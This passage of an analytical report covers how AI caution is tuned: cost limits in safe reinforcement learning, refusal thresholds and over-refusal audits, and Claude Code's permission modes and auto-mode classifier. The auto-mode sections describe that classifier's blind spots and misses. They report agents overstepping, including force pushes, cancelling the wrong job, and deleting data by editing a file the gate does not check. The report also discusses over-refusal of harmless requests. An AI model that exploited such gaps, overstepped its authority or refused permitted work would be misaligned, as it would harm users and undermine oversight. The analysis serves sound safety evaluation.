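Weights would transfer even less well. Between the two limits, each unit of cost was worth about 0.18 points of reward on Push and about 25 on Humanoid, roughly 140 times as much. These figures are rough because results vary between training runs, but no single weight could suit both tasks.

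Li and colleagues conclude that limits should rise with the difficulty of the task. That is sensible for a benchmark, because algorithms can't be compared under a limit that none of them can work within. On real streets, the same rule would make people who live near a difficult crossing accept more collisions than people near an easy one. A regulator could instead decide from the same drop in performance that the robot isn't ready for the difficult crossing.

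### Choosing the limit after training

Most methods build the limit into the policy, so changing the limit requires retraining. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that take the limit as an input. Each step in a set of recorded runs is labelled with the reward and cost from the rest of that run, and the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and these two numbers. After training, a deployer enters a target reward and a target cost, and the policy picks actions that typically led to such results. The deployer can then use the same policy with a strict limit in a hospital corridor and a looser one in an empty warehouse.

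The simplest version of this method can miss the requested cost. It learns to imitate runs that match both targets, without treating cost as a limit and reward as something to increase. If few recorded runs were both fast and safe, the program also has little to imitate when asked for such a run. Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the requested and actual results that is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the lowest share of recorded runs, from any starting point, that match the request. This factor is 12 when α is 10%. When α is 0.1%, it is 1,002, which is so large that the bound guarantees very little.

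Their own method adds a cost penalty whose weight adjusts automatically, and it gives more influence to recordings that combine high reward with low cost. In their tests on a standard benchmark, it balanced reward and cost better than earlier methods.

An adjustable limit moves a decision from the developer to the deployer, who usually knows the site better but has not seen the training data. A deployer who sets the limit to zero may believe that the robot will have no collisions. The developer could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing the measured cost for each limit and blocking limits that the training data does not support.

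### When nobody has written the limit down

In the examples so far, somebody has defined the cost and chosen the limit d. Li and colleagues study the case where people can recognise an unsafe run but cannot state the rule they are applying. An annotator compares and labels runs, as the operator of the four-legged robot did, and software infers a cost function and a limit from those judgements.

The standard statistical model for such comparisons led the robots to exceed their cost limits. On Goal, Push and Button, their costs were about 27, 42 and 51, while the true limits were 20, 35 and 40. A comparison shows which run was worse but not by how much. Most runs have low costs, but a few have very high ones because a robot that has hit one obstacle tends to hit more. The model missed these extreme runs and so underestimated the average cost. Li and colleagues added an extra margin to the estimated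 cost of unsafe runs, which reduced the robots' costs to about 19, 35 and 38.

The labels in these tests came from software that knew the true costs, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well people would label. When the researchers made 30% of the labels wrong, the corrected method no longer estimated costs better than the standard one on Goal.

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, treat the limit as a fact the system must discover, such as the traffic laws a self-driving car must follow in an unfamiliar country or the safe dose of a new drug in a trial. Their algorithm estimates the limit from recent noisy readings. A cautious version assumes that the true limit is at the strict end of the range the data allow, and a bold version assumes the lenient end. They prove that total violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so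 a hundred times as many runs produce about ten times the violations.

Measurements can establish a factual limit, such as the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, but not how many patients should be allowed to suffer side effects in return for a cure.

### Penalising lost options

All of these methods can miss a harm that nobody included in the cost. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes a method that tries to limit such side effects without listing them. The agent has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal from its current position. For every possible action, it calculates how much these estimates would change compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the total change multiplied by a weight w, which the designer sets. Gains count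 as well as losses, so the penalty discourages the agent both from breaking things and from acquiring abilities it doesn't need.

Suppose a warehouse robot can save one point of reward by shoving a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. The robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each. Shoving the crate cuts one of these scores to 4, a loss of 6 out of 30, or 0.2. Going around the crate leaves all three scores unchanged. The robot takes the detour if the penalty, 0.2 × w, is more than the one point saved, so the penalty weight w must be above 5. Because the loss is divided by the total of 30, the scale of the auxiliary goals doesn't matter, but the scale of the main reward does. If the shortcut saved ten points, w would have to be above 50.

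Turner and colleagues chose the weight by experiment. They ran the agent in small grid worlds with a range of values and checked whether it finished its task without causing the side effect built into each world. A designer can do the same, starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. The experimenters knew which side effect to check for, but in a real warehouse the penalty is meant to prevent ones that nobody thought of, so it is hard to know when to stop lowering the weight.

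### A penalty high enough for complete safety

With any moderate weight, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calculates how large the penalty must be to make violations never worthwhile. The paper adds a layer to a finished agent without retraining it. At each step, the layer decides whether to let the agent act or ask a human, while the human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or check it. (A later section covers permission requests in deployed agents.) The human can change or stop an action only when the layer asks and the human checks. The layer and the human share one score, which falls by w for each unsafe action and by smaller amounts for each question and each check.

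According to their theorem, every best-scoring pair of strategies is completely safe if

w > (cost of asking + cost of checking) / ((1 − γ) × p)

The discount factor γ is the value of a point at the next step relative to a point now. The quantity p is the smallest chance of ever taking an unsafe action among all pairs of strategies that are not completely safe.

Suppose asking and checking each subtract 1 from the reward, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an unsafe strategy has at least a p = 0.01 chance of a violation. The most wasteful safe strategy asks and checks at every step forever, for a total discounted loss of 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. An unsafe strategy loses at least 0.01 × w on average, where w is the penalty weight. Setting w above 20,000 ensures that this loss exceeds 200.

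The proof has a gap because it applies the full penalty to every violation, although the score discounts later events. If the 1% risk arises only at step 200, discounting reduces the penalty to about 13% of its full value, so by the same reasoning the penalty would have to be set at about 149,000.

The larger problem is that nobody knows p. If p were 0.0001, the penalty would have to exceed two million. Testing can't establish p, because p is the chance of a violation under the least risky unsafe strategy, which may be one nobody has tried. When strategies can involve chance, p may not exist, because there may be no least risky unsafe strategy. A strategy that skips a vital check once in a million times is unsafe, but another could skip it once in a billion.

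Overman and Bayati's experiments used much smaller penalties. In a grid world with patches of lava, the penalty was 50, and asking and checking cost 0.1 each. With γ = 0.99, this penalty satisfies the formula only if every unsafe pair of strategies has more than a 40% chance of a violation. The trained pair nevertheless had no violations in its test runs. Satisfying the formula is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller penalty may work. But the researchers ran 50 tests at each stage of training, and a pair with a 1% chance of a violation would pass all 50 about 60% of the time.

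Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent's added layer and one as the human, on 114 simulated office and household tasks, and tested them on 30 others. The models learned to ask and check at about 99% of the risky steps and at fewer than 4% of the safe ones. They had set penalties of 3 for asking and 3 for checking so that this selective behaviour would score best. In one task, a user wants a smart lock to admit everyone invited by email to a party. Acting without a check carries an 80% risk of admitting the wrong people, and the penalty for doing so is 40, so the expected loss is 32, compared with 6 for asking and checking. If the risk were 10%, the expected loss of acting without a check would be 4, and the best strategy would be to unlock the door without asking.

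## Setting a refusal threshold

In the smart-lock example, asking and checking carries a penalty of 6 and a wrong unlocking carries a penalty of 40. The agent should therefore ask whenever the risk is above a threshold of 15%, because 15% of 40 is 6. A chatbot similarly has to choose between refusing and answering a doubtful request. It refuses when the risk is above its refusal threshold, so a lower threshold makes it more cautious.

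### Scores and trained tendencies

Some thresholds are explicit. A classifier separate from the chatbot scores the request or the draft answer, and an engineer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, which returns a score for each category of harmful content. Anyone with access to the settings can read and log the threshold, and change it within minutes.

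Chatbots also refuse requests without any filter, because their developers trained them on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. The resulting threshold isn't stored as a setting, so the only way to measure it is to send the model many requests and count the refusals.

Training is also a clumsy way to adjust caution. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five language models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic. When the training examples consisted only of refusals, all five refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 30 training steps. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers partly restored the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the best mixture differed from model to model.

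The researchers then trained the models a second time, on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Qwen 7B's refusal rate fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless requests and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. With the same method, a Llama model's refusal rate rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless requests and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. People therefore can't tell from a developer's announcement of "additional safety training" whether the model became more or less cautious.

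### The break-even rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let r be the cost of refusing a harmless request and a the cost of answering a harmful one. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × r, since it does damage only if the request was harmless. Answering has an expected cost of p × a. Refusing is the better choice when p × a is larger than (1 − p) × r, which rearranges to

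p > r / (r + a)

If answering a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold for refusal is a 50% chance of harm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and a request right at the threshold has a 99% chance of being harmless. Refusing that request can still be reasonable, just as an airline grounds a plane on weak evidence of a defect because flying a defective plane is much worse than grounding a sound one.

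The cost *a* depends on the subject. A request for an insult and a request for help with a biological weapon shouldn't share a threshold, even if the classifier is equally sure about both. The cost should include only the harm that a refusal prevents. If the person can find the same answer with a search engine, *a* is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

The rule needs p to be a real probability. A classifier that returns 0.8 has not necessarily found an 80% chance of harm, and an engineer who puts raw scores into the formula will get a threshold that means nothing in particular. (A later section covers how to match scores to measured rates.)

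A system can also do something between refusing and answering. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, so that it declines a harmful request and then explains why or suggests something safe. On sets of harmful requests, a Llama model adjusted this way offered a safe alternative 51.9% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the best rival method. If people whose harmless requests are refused also get something useful, r falls, and the rule favours a lower threshold.

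### One million requests

Imagine a service that receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its engineers are considering two cut-offs for the same classifier.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 9,999 |
| Loose | 80 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the requests that the strict setting refuses are harmful, because harmless requests are so common. Both settings still look accurate when judged by the share of harmless requests they wrongly refuse, which is only 1% even for the strict one.

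Moving from the loose setting to the strict one prevents 15 more harmful answers and adds about 9,000 wrong refusals, or about 600 for each harmful answer prevented. Anyone who chooses the strict setting accepts this trade-off, even if nobody has calculated it. The break-even rule gives the same ratio. About 9,000 requests score between the two cut-offs, and one in 601 is harmful, so refusing them makes sense only if a harmful answer is more than 600 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

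Under the strict setting, the service wrongly refuses an average of 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. For the last 15 catches, the ratio is about six times higher, so a manager who sees only the average will underestimate how many harmless requests were refused to get them.

The number of extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented also depends on who uses the service. If only 10 requests in a million were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the strict setting would produce about 6,000 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented. With 1,000 harmful requests in a million, it would produce about 60. The same filter at the same cut-off could therefore involve a very different trade-off in a homework helper for schools than in an anonymous public chatbot.

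### An audit of 21 models

Tightening a single classifier's threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested whether the same tradeoff holds between different models, so that the model that refuses most is the safest. It compared 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All of them are now old, and many are small.

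The researchers used four sets of English prompts and collected more than 7.1 million responses. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely.

Across the models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmful compliance fell in a straight line as over-refusal rose, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table shows results for some of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless requests worded like dangerous ones.

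| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The first two models fit the expected trade-off, since one is cautious and the other permissive. Qwen-2.5-32B did better than either on both measures. Airavata, a model from India, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely.

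Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from a near-zero correlation that a model's refusal rate is essentially unrelated to its vulnerability to harmful prompts. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation is near zero only when Airavata is included. Among the other models, the OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones.

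The results still support the narrower conclusion that the models do not share one trade-off curve between over-refusal and unsafe answers. Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-7B had almost the same over-refusal rate, but one gave no unsafe answers and the other gave them to nearly 30% of the harmful prompts. Someone comparing two products therefore can't assume that the one that refuses more is safer.

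It also follows that arguing over the threshold is sometimes the wrong argument. In the million-request example, a better classifier might catch 95 harmful requests while refusing only 1,000 harmless ones, and nobody would then have to decide whether 600 wrong refusals are worth one harmful answer. Zbib and colleagues saw an improvement of this kind when they added a ready-made filter, Llama Guard 3, to a model called Fanar. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 28.8% to 5.4%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 74.7% to 82.2%. The gain was not dependable. After the researchers had given the five models safety training of their own, the same filter lowered the refusal of harmful requests in four of them. (Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic.)

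### Who gets refused, and who is counting

Average refusal rates conceal large differences between groups of people. On another of the audit's prompt sets, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to answer a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

Refusal rates also depend on how people write. Zbib and colleagues converted a set of prompts from Modern Standard Arabic into Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters. Before any extra training, their Llama model refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts in the standard form and 49.6% in Arabizi. Another model, Fanar, refused 93.3% of the harmful prompts in the standard form but only 43.8% in Arabizi. Some of the converted prompts read unnaturally, so the exact figures may not hold for real users, but a developer who tests only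 the standard language would miss these shifts.

Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model repeat the judging. The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that helped indirectly or mixed help with warnings. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. A company that had promised to stay below 1% would pass with the first judge and fail with the second, so whoever chooses the judge also has some control over the threshold.

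Counting refusals avoids part of this difficulty but doesn't directly measure harm. Zbib and colleagues report that people examined 44 responses in which models had failed to refuse a harmful request properly and found that 25 were harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

### One cut-off for several models

Zbib and colleagues show why a single cut-off, prescribed by a regulator for every system, would fail. For each of five models, they scored how strongly the model's internal activity resembled the activity associated with refusing. They tuned a cut-off for each model on 256 harmless and 256 harmful prompts and tested it on about 12,000 others.

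| Model | Tuned cut-off | Harmless prompts above it | Harmful prompts above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.38 | 19.5% | 93.5% |
| ALLaM | 2.2 | 27.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 11.4 | 14.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.5 | 6.4% | 83.3% |
| Fanar | 61.6 | 16.5% | 82.4% |

The highest cut-off is about 160 times the lowest because each model's scores have their own scale, much as a penalty weight depends on the scale of the reward. Rescaling the scores would remove that difference, but the last two columns would still differ. With the same tuning procedure, one model flagged 6.4% of harmless prompts and another flagged 27.5%.

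Kwon and colleagues use a score that always lies between −1 and 1, so differences of scale matter less. They tried five cut-offs on two models, and a cut-off of zero gave the best overall accuracy on both (89.5% on Llama-3.1 and 92.0% on Qwen2.5). At 0.2, the system caught 56.3% of harmful prompts on Llama-3.1 and 1.0% on Qwen2.5. The same cut-off can therefore work for different models when there is a good reason for choosing it, but a small change from it may barely affect one model and disable the filter on another.

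A common target for results works better across models than a common cut-off, though the over-refusal it causes varies by model. Zbib and colleagues looked for the version of each trained model that refused the fewest harmless requests while refusing at least 90% of harmful ones, then raised the requirement to 95%. No version of Fanar could meet the stricter target, which increased over-refusal in the other models by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points.

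Chang and colleagues fit the whole refusal rule separately for each model. Their system lets the chatbot write a first response, then estimates from the request whether a refusal is appropriate. If the estimate is above an upper threshold, the system replaces an answer with a refusal. If it is below a lower threshold, the system makes the chatbot reconsider a refusal. Between the two, the first response stands. This middle range allows for cases where the filter is unsure, but somebody has to choose two numbers for every model. The system can always impose a refusal, but it can't guarantee that a second attempt will produce a useful answer.

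### Who may change a filter

In Chang and colleagues' design, the model's provider or the application's owner runs the filter, and the user sees only the final response. Commercial services differ in how they divide control between the provider and the application developer.

According to Google's documentation, developers using the Gemini API to build the company's models into their own products could choose a blocking level in 2025. For each of several categories, including harassment and dangerous content, they could block material with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, or block nothing. They could not adjust a few core protections, such as those against material that endangers children.

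Microsoft kept more control over the filters in its Azure OpenAI service in the same year. Customers could choose among levels of strictness in each category on their own, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

Google based its levels on how likely the material was to be unsafe, while Microsoft based its levels on how severe it was. The break-even rule requires both likelihood and severity, because a 5% chance of helping with a serious attack can be worse than a 90% chance of producing an insult. A developer who selects "medium" on either service sets only part of the trade-off, and the provider sets the rest through its choice of categories and scoring.

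Open-weight models need no one's approval. Zbib and colleagues changed the refusal rates of five downloaded models through their own training, and anyone with similar skills and hardware could train a model towards fewer refusals. (The next section turns to classifiers that approve an agent's actions, and a later one asks whether users should hold settings like these.)

### Anthropic's release hold

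A provider can also decide that no available threshold is good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic separately decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, as Nolan describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

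The break-even rule helps explain why a more capable model would need a better classifier. If a model can give more effective help with an attack, a harmful answer does more harm. Suppose one harmful answer used to be as bad as 600 wrong refusals and is now as bad as 6,000. The threshold then falls from about 0.17% to about 0.017%, and an unchanged classifier will refuse many more harmless requests. Keeping the old threshold would avoid those refusals but let through requests that the company now considers too dangerous to answer. Improving the classifier reduces both problems. Until that work is done, holding the model back is equivalent to refusing every request from the general public.

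Anthropic decided what standard the filters must meet, judged that they had failed it, and will judge when they pass. The passage CyberScoop quotes gives no error rate at which the hold would end, so an outsider can't tell whether the company is waiting for fewer harmful answers, fewer wrong refusals or both. A hospital or software firm willing to accept either kind of error in return for earlier access has no setting it can change.

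Anthropic bore some of the burden of the delays. Amodei calls them costly and says the company also restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had earlier held back another model, Mythos, for four months. But the delays also affected people who would have used the models for harmless work, and so far Anthropic alone has decided how long they should wait.

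## Setting what an agent may do without asking

An agent's permission mode is a conservatism parameter with only a few possible values. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes six.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit the source code |
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
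| Accept edits | Also change files in the project folder, and copy, move or delete them there |
| Auto | Also take any action that a second model, the classifier, lets through |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user listed in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Manual, Auto and Bypass permissions run from high λ to low. "Don't ask" doesn't fit that order. It is stricter than Manual, since nobody can approve an unlisted action on the spot, yet it never interrupts anyone. How often a system asks is therefore not a reliable measure of how cautious or safe it is.

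### Why more prompts can mean less protection

A permission prompt protects people only if somebody reads it. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its prompts (93% in Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026, 97% in its August announcement). That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because the overall rate doesn't show what they do when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

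The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue, and it can make a stricter rule less safe. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of them dangerous. Under one rule, the agent asks for approval of the 20 riskiest-looking actions, which include the dangerous one 90% of the time. If the user catches 17% of the dangerous actions they are shown, they stop this one about 15% of the time. Under a stricter rule, the agent asks about all 200 actions. If the dangerous one comes up after the first 50 prompts, the user stops it about 5% of the time, a third as often as under the first rule.

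The study is good evidence that habitual clicking is a weak safeguard against blatant commands. It is weaker evidence about people guarding their own work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. It also measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands probably had little to do with the testers' tasks, which makes them easy to catch for a classifier that compares each action with what the user requested.

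Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 instead of 937. A careful reviewer might add much more. Anthropic conceded in its March post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

### How auto mode decides

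Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available on 10 July. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that, at launch, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it.

In the March design, most actions never reached the classifier. Claude Code automatically allowed reading, searching and anything covered by a user's narrow allow rules. It also allowed file edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version control. The classifier checked the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

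It worked in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gave a yes-or-no answer. If it flagged an action, the model looked again and reasoned before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
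|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lowers λ, which removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more than twice as many oversteps through. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this. A blocked agent usually tries another route, so one false alarm does little harm, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. The more cautious filter would therefore have brought back the prompts and the approval fatigue they cause.

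The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. Part of the difficulty comes from a deliberate limit on what the classifier sees. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier's decision and hostile text in a web page from reaching it directly. It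 also means that if the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

### The change of default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. A default set by a Team administrator also stayed in place. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

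That exemption soon ended. Version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default as in force on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week on individual and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual. Other users can return to Manual with a keystroke, and their administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off for everyone.

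Besides the tester study, Anthropic supported the change with data from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

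These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, auto mode would have a slightly higher overall rate of serious harm, 0.072% compared with 0.063%. Anthropic's announcement does not give the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own modes, and some chose manual review because their work was risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual review were the better safeguard. The comparison shows that manual approval failed to prevent serious harm in a meaningful share of flagged sessions, but it can't show that switching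 modes would have prevented it.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is evidence of real improvement, though against synthetic attacks designed to be difficult.

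### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and found far worse figures. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it covers and how sensitive the environment is. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent should cancel job-dev-4812-a and leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

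The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and examined all 253 actions that would have changed something. Another language model judged each action against a fixed rule defining which items each prompt authorised. A person rechecked 50 of the judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
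| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits explain part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, so it allowed these. The exemption suits source code, which programmers can restore, but not a file that controls a running system. The current documentation still exempts edits in the working folder, except those to a list of protected paths.

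The task of deleting stored files also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

That is still nearly four times Anthropic's figure, and the remaining difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected oversteps that somebody had noticed in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with nearly identical names, so a classifier that can't see the list of jobs or their owners has little to go on. Their figures fit this explanation. The miss rate was 94% when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it covered a broad group, which suggests that the classifier reacts to large deletions more than to wrong ones. (The mix of tasks accounts for some of that difference.)

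Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates were measured on different workloads and do not contradict each other. Still, their benchmark tests an especially hard form of the kind of overstep the classifier was designed to stop. Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that deletes remote branches after being asked to "clean up old branches" and one that picks a job by name similarity after being asked to "cancel my job".

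In the benchmark, the gate also made little difference to the final result. With all checks bypassed, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. That is a difference of four tasks out of 128, with one run of each. The rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for restarting services but fell slightly for deleting stored files.

Nobody gave the same 253 actions to human reviewers, so the benchmark doesn't show whether people would have done better. Someone reading their fiftieth prompt could easily miss the name of a neighbouring job. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, including its underlying model, and the figures may have changed too.

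### Whose rule wins

Which actions auto mode blocks depends on Anthropic's default rules and any rules that organisations and users add in plain language. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how these rules combine.

Claude Code applies permission rules before the classifier. An organisation can install managed settings on every developer's machine. Claude Code refuses any command listed under `permissions.deny` in those settings, in every mode, and users can't override the rule. An "ask" rule forces a prompt even in auto mode. Both kinds of rule match the text of a command, so a rule for "git push" misses the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push".

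The classifier then applies four steps to whatever remains:

1. A hard block (`hard_deny`) stops the action whatever the user asked for. By default this covers sending private data outside the organisation.
2. A soft block (`soft_deny`) stops destructive actions such as force pushes, unless one of the next two steps lifts it.
3. An exception (`allow`) lifts a matching soft block.
4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft block. "Force-push this branch" is explicit enough, and "clean up the repo" is not.

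Even a hard block is unconditional only within auto mode. A user can switch to Manual and approve the action, or run the command themselves. An organisation that wants a firm limit needs `permissions.deny`.

The user's own words strongly influence what auto mode allows. In *Ajar* (2026), a test of several agent defences, auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction to make the call was in the user's message. That may be reasonable when the user understands the command, but it offers little protection to someone who pastes in instructions from a stranger. Restrictions stated in conversation also work, but less reliably. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop old messages to save space.

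Developers can't delete a company's soft block in Claude Code, but they can cancel its effect by adding an exception. Suppose a company adds a soft block on deployments to its test servers, and a developer adds a personal exception allowing them. Claude Code merges the company's rules with the developer's, and exceptions override soft blocks regardless of who wrote them, so the deployment goes ahead. The company could prevent this by making the rule a hard block, but that would also block deployments that a developer explicitly and properly requests.

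An administrator can also weaken the rules by accident. A custom list of soft blocks replaces Anthropic's whole list unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. Someone who adds one new prohibition and forgets that entry removes the built-in blocks on force pushes and production deployments.

Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules in a settings file stored in a project's repository, the shared folder that holds its code. Otherwise, anyone able to add a file to the repository could grant exceptions on the computer of everyone who opens it. For the same reason, a project file can't start a session in the mode that bypasses permissions.

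If a project file requests auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request but, according to Anthropic's documentation, then applies its built-in default instead of the mode the user saved. That default is now auto mode, so a user who had saved Manual could still end up in auto mode. However, according to a troubleshooting note in the same document, such sessions start in Manual, so administrators should test this protection before relying on it.

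The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that often sits in the repository. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a restrictive instruction, "never force push", but doesn't explain what happens when the file contains a permissive one. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats instructions in project files as preferences and permission rules as controls, which is a sound reason to put important limits in permission rules.

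Some settings belong to Anthropic alone. Customers can't change the limits of three and 20 blocks, and the company can turn auto mode off remotely. For the settings that customers do control, Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives the organisation's value priority over a user's, except that a user's stricter value still counts for some security settings. (A later section covers general rules for dividing authority.)

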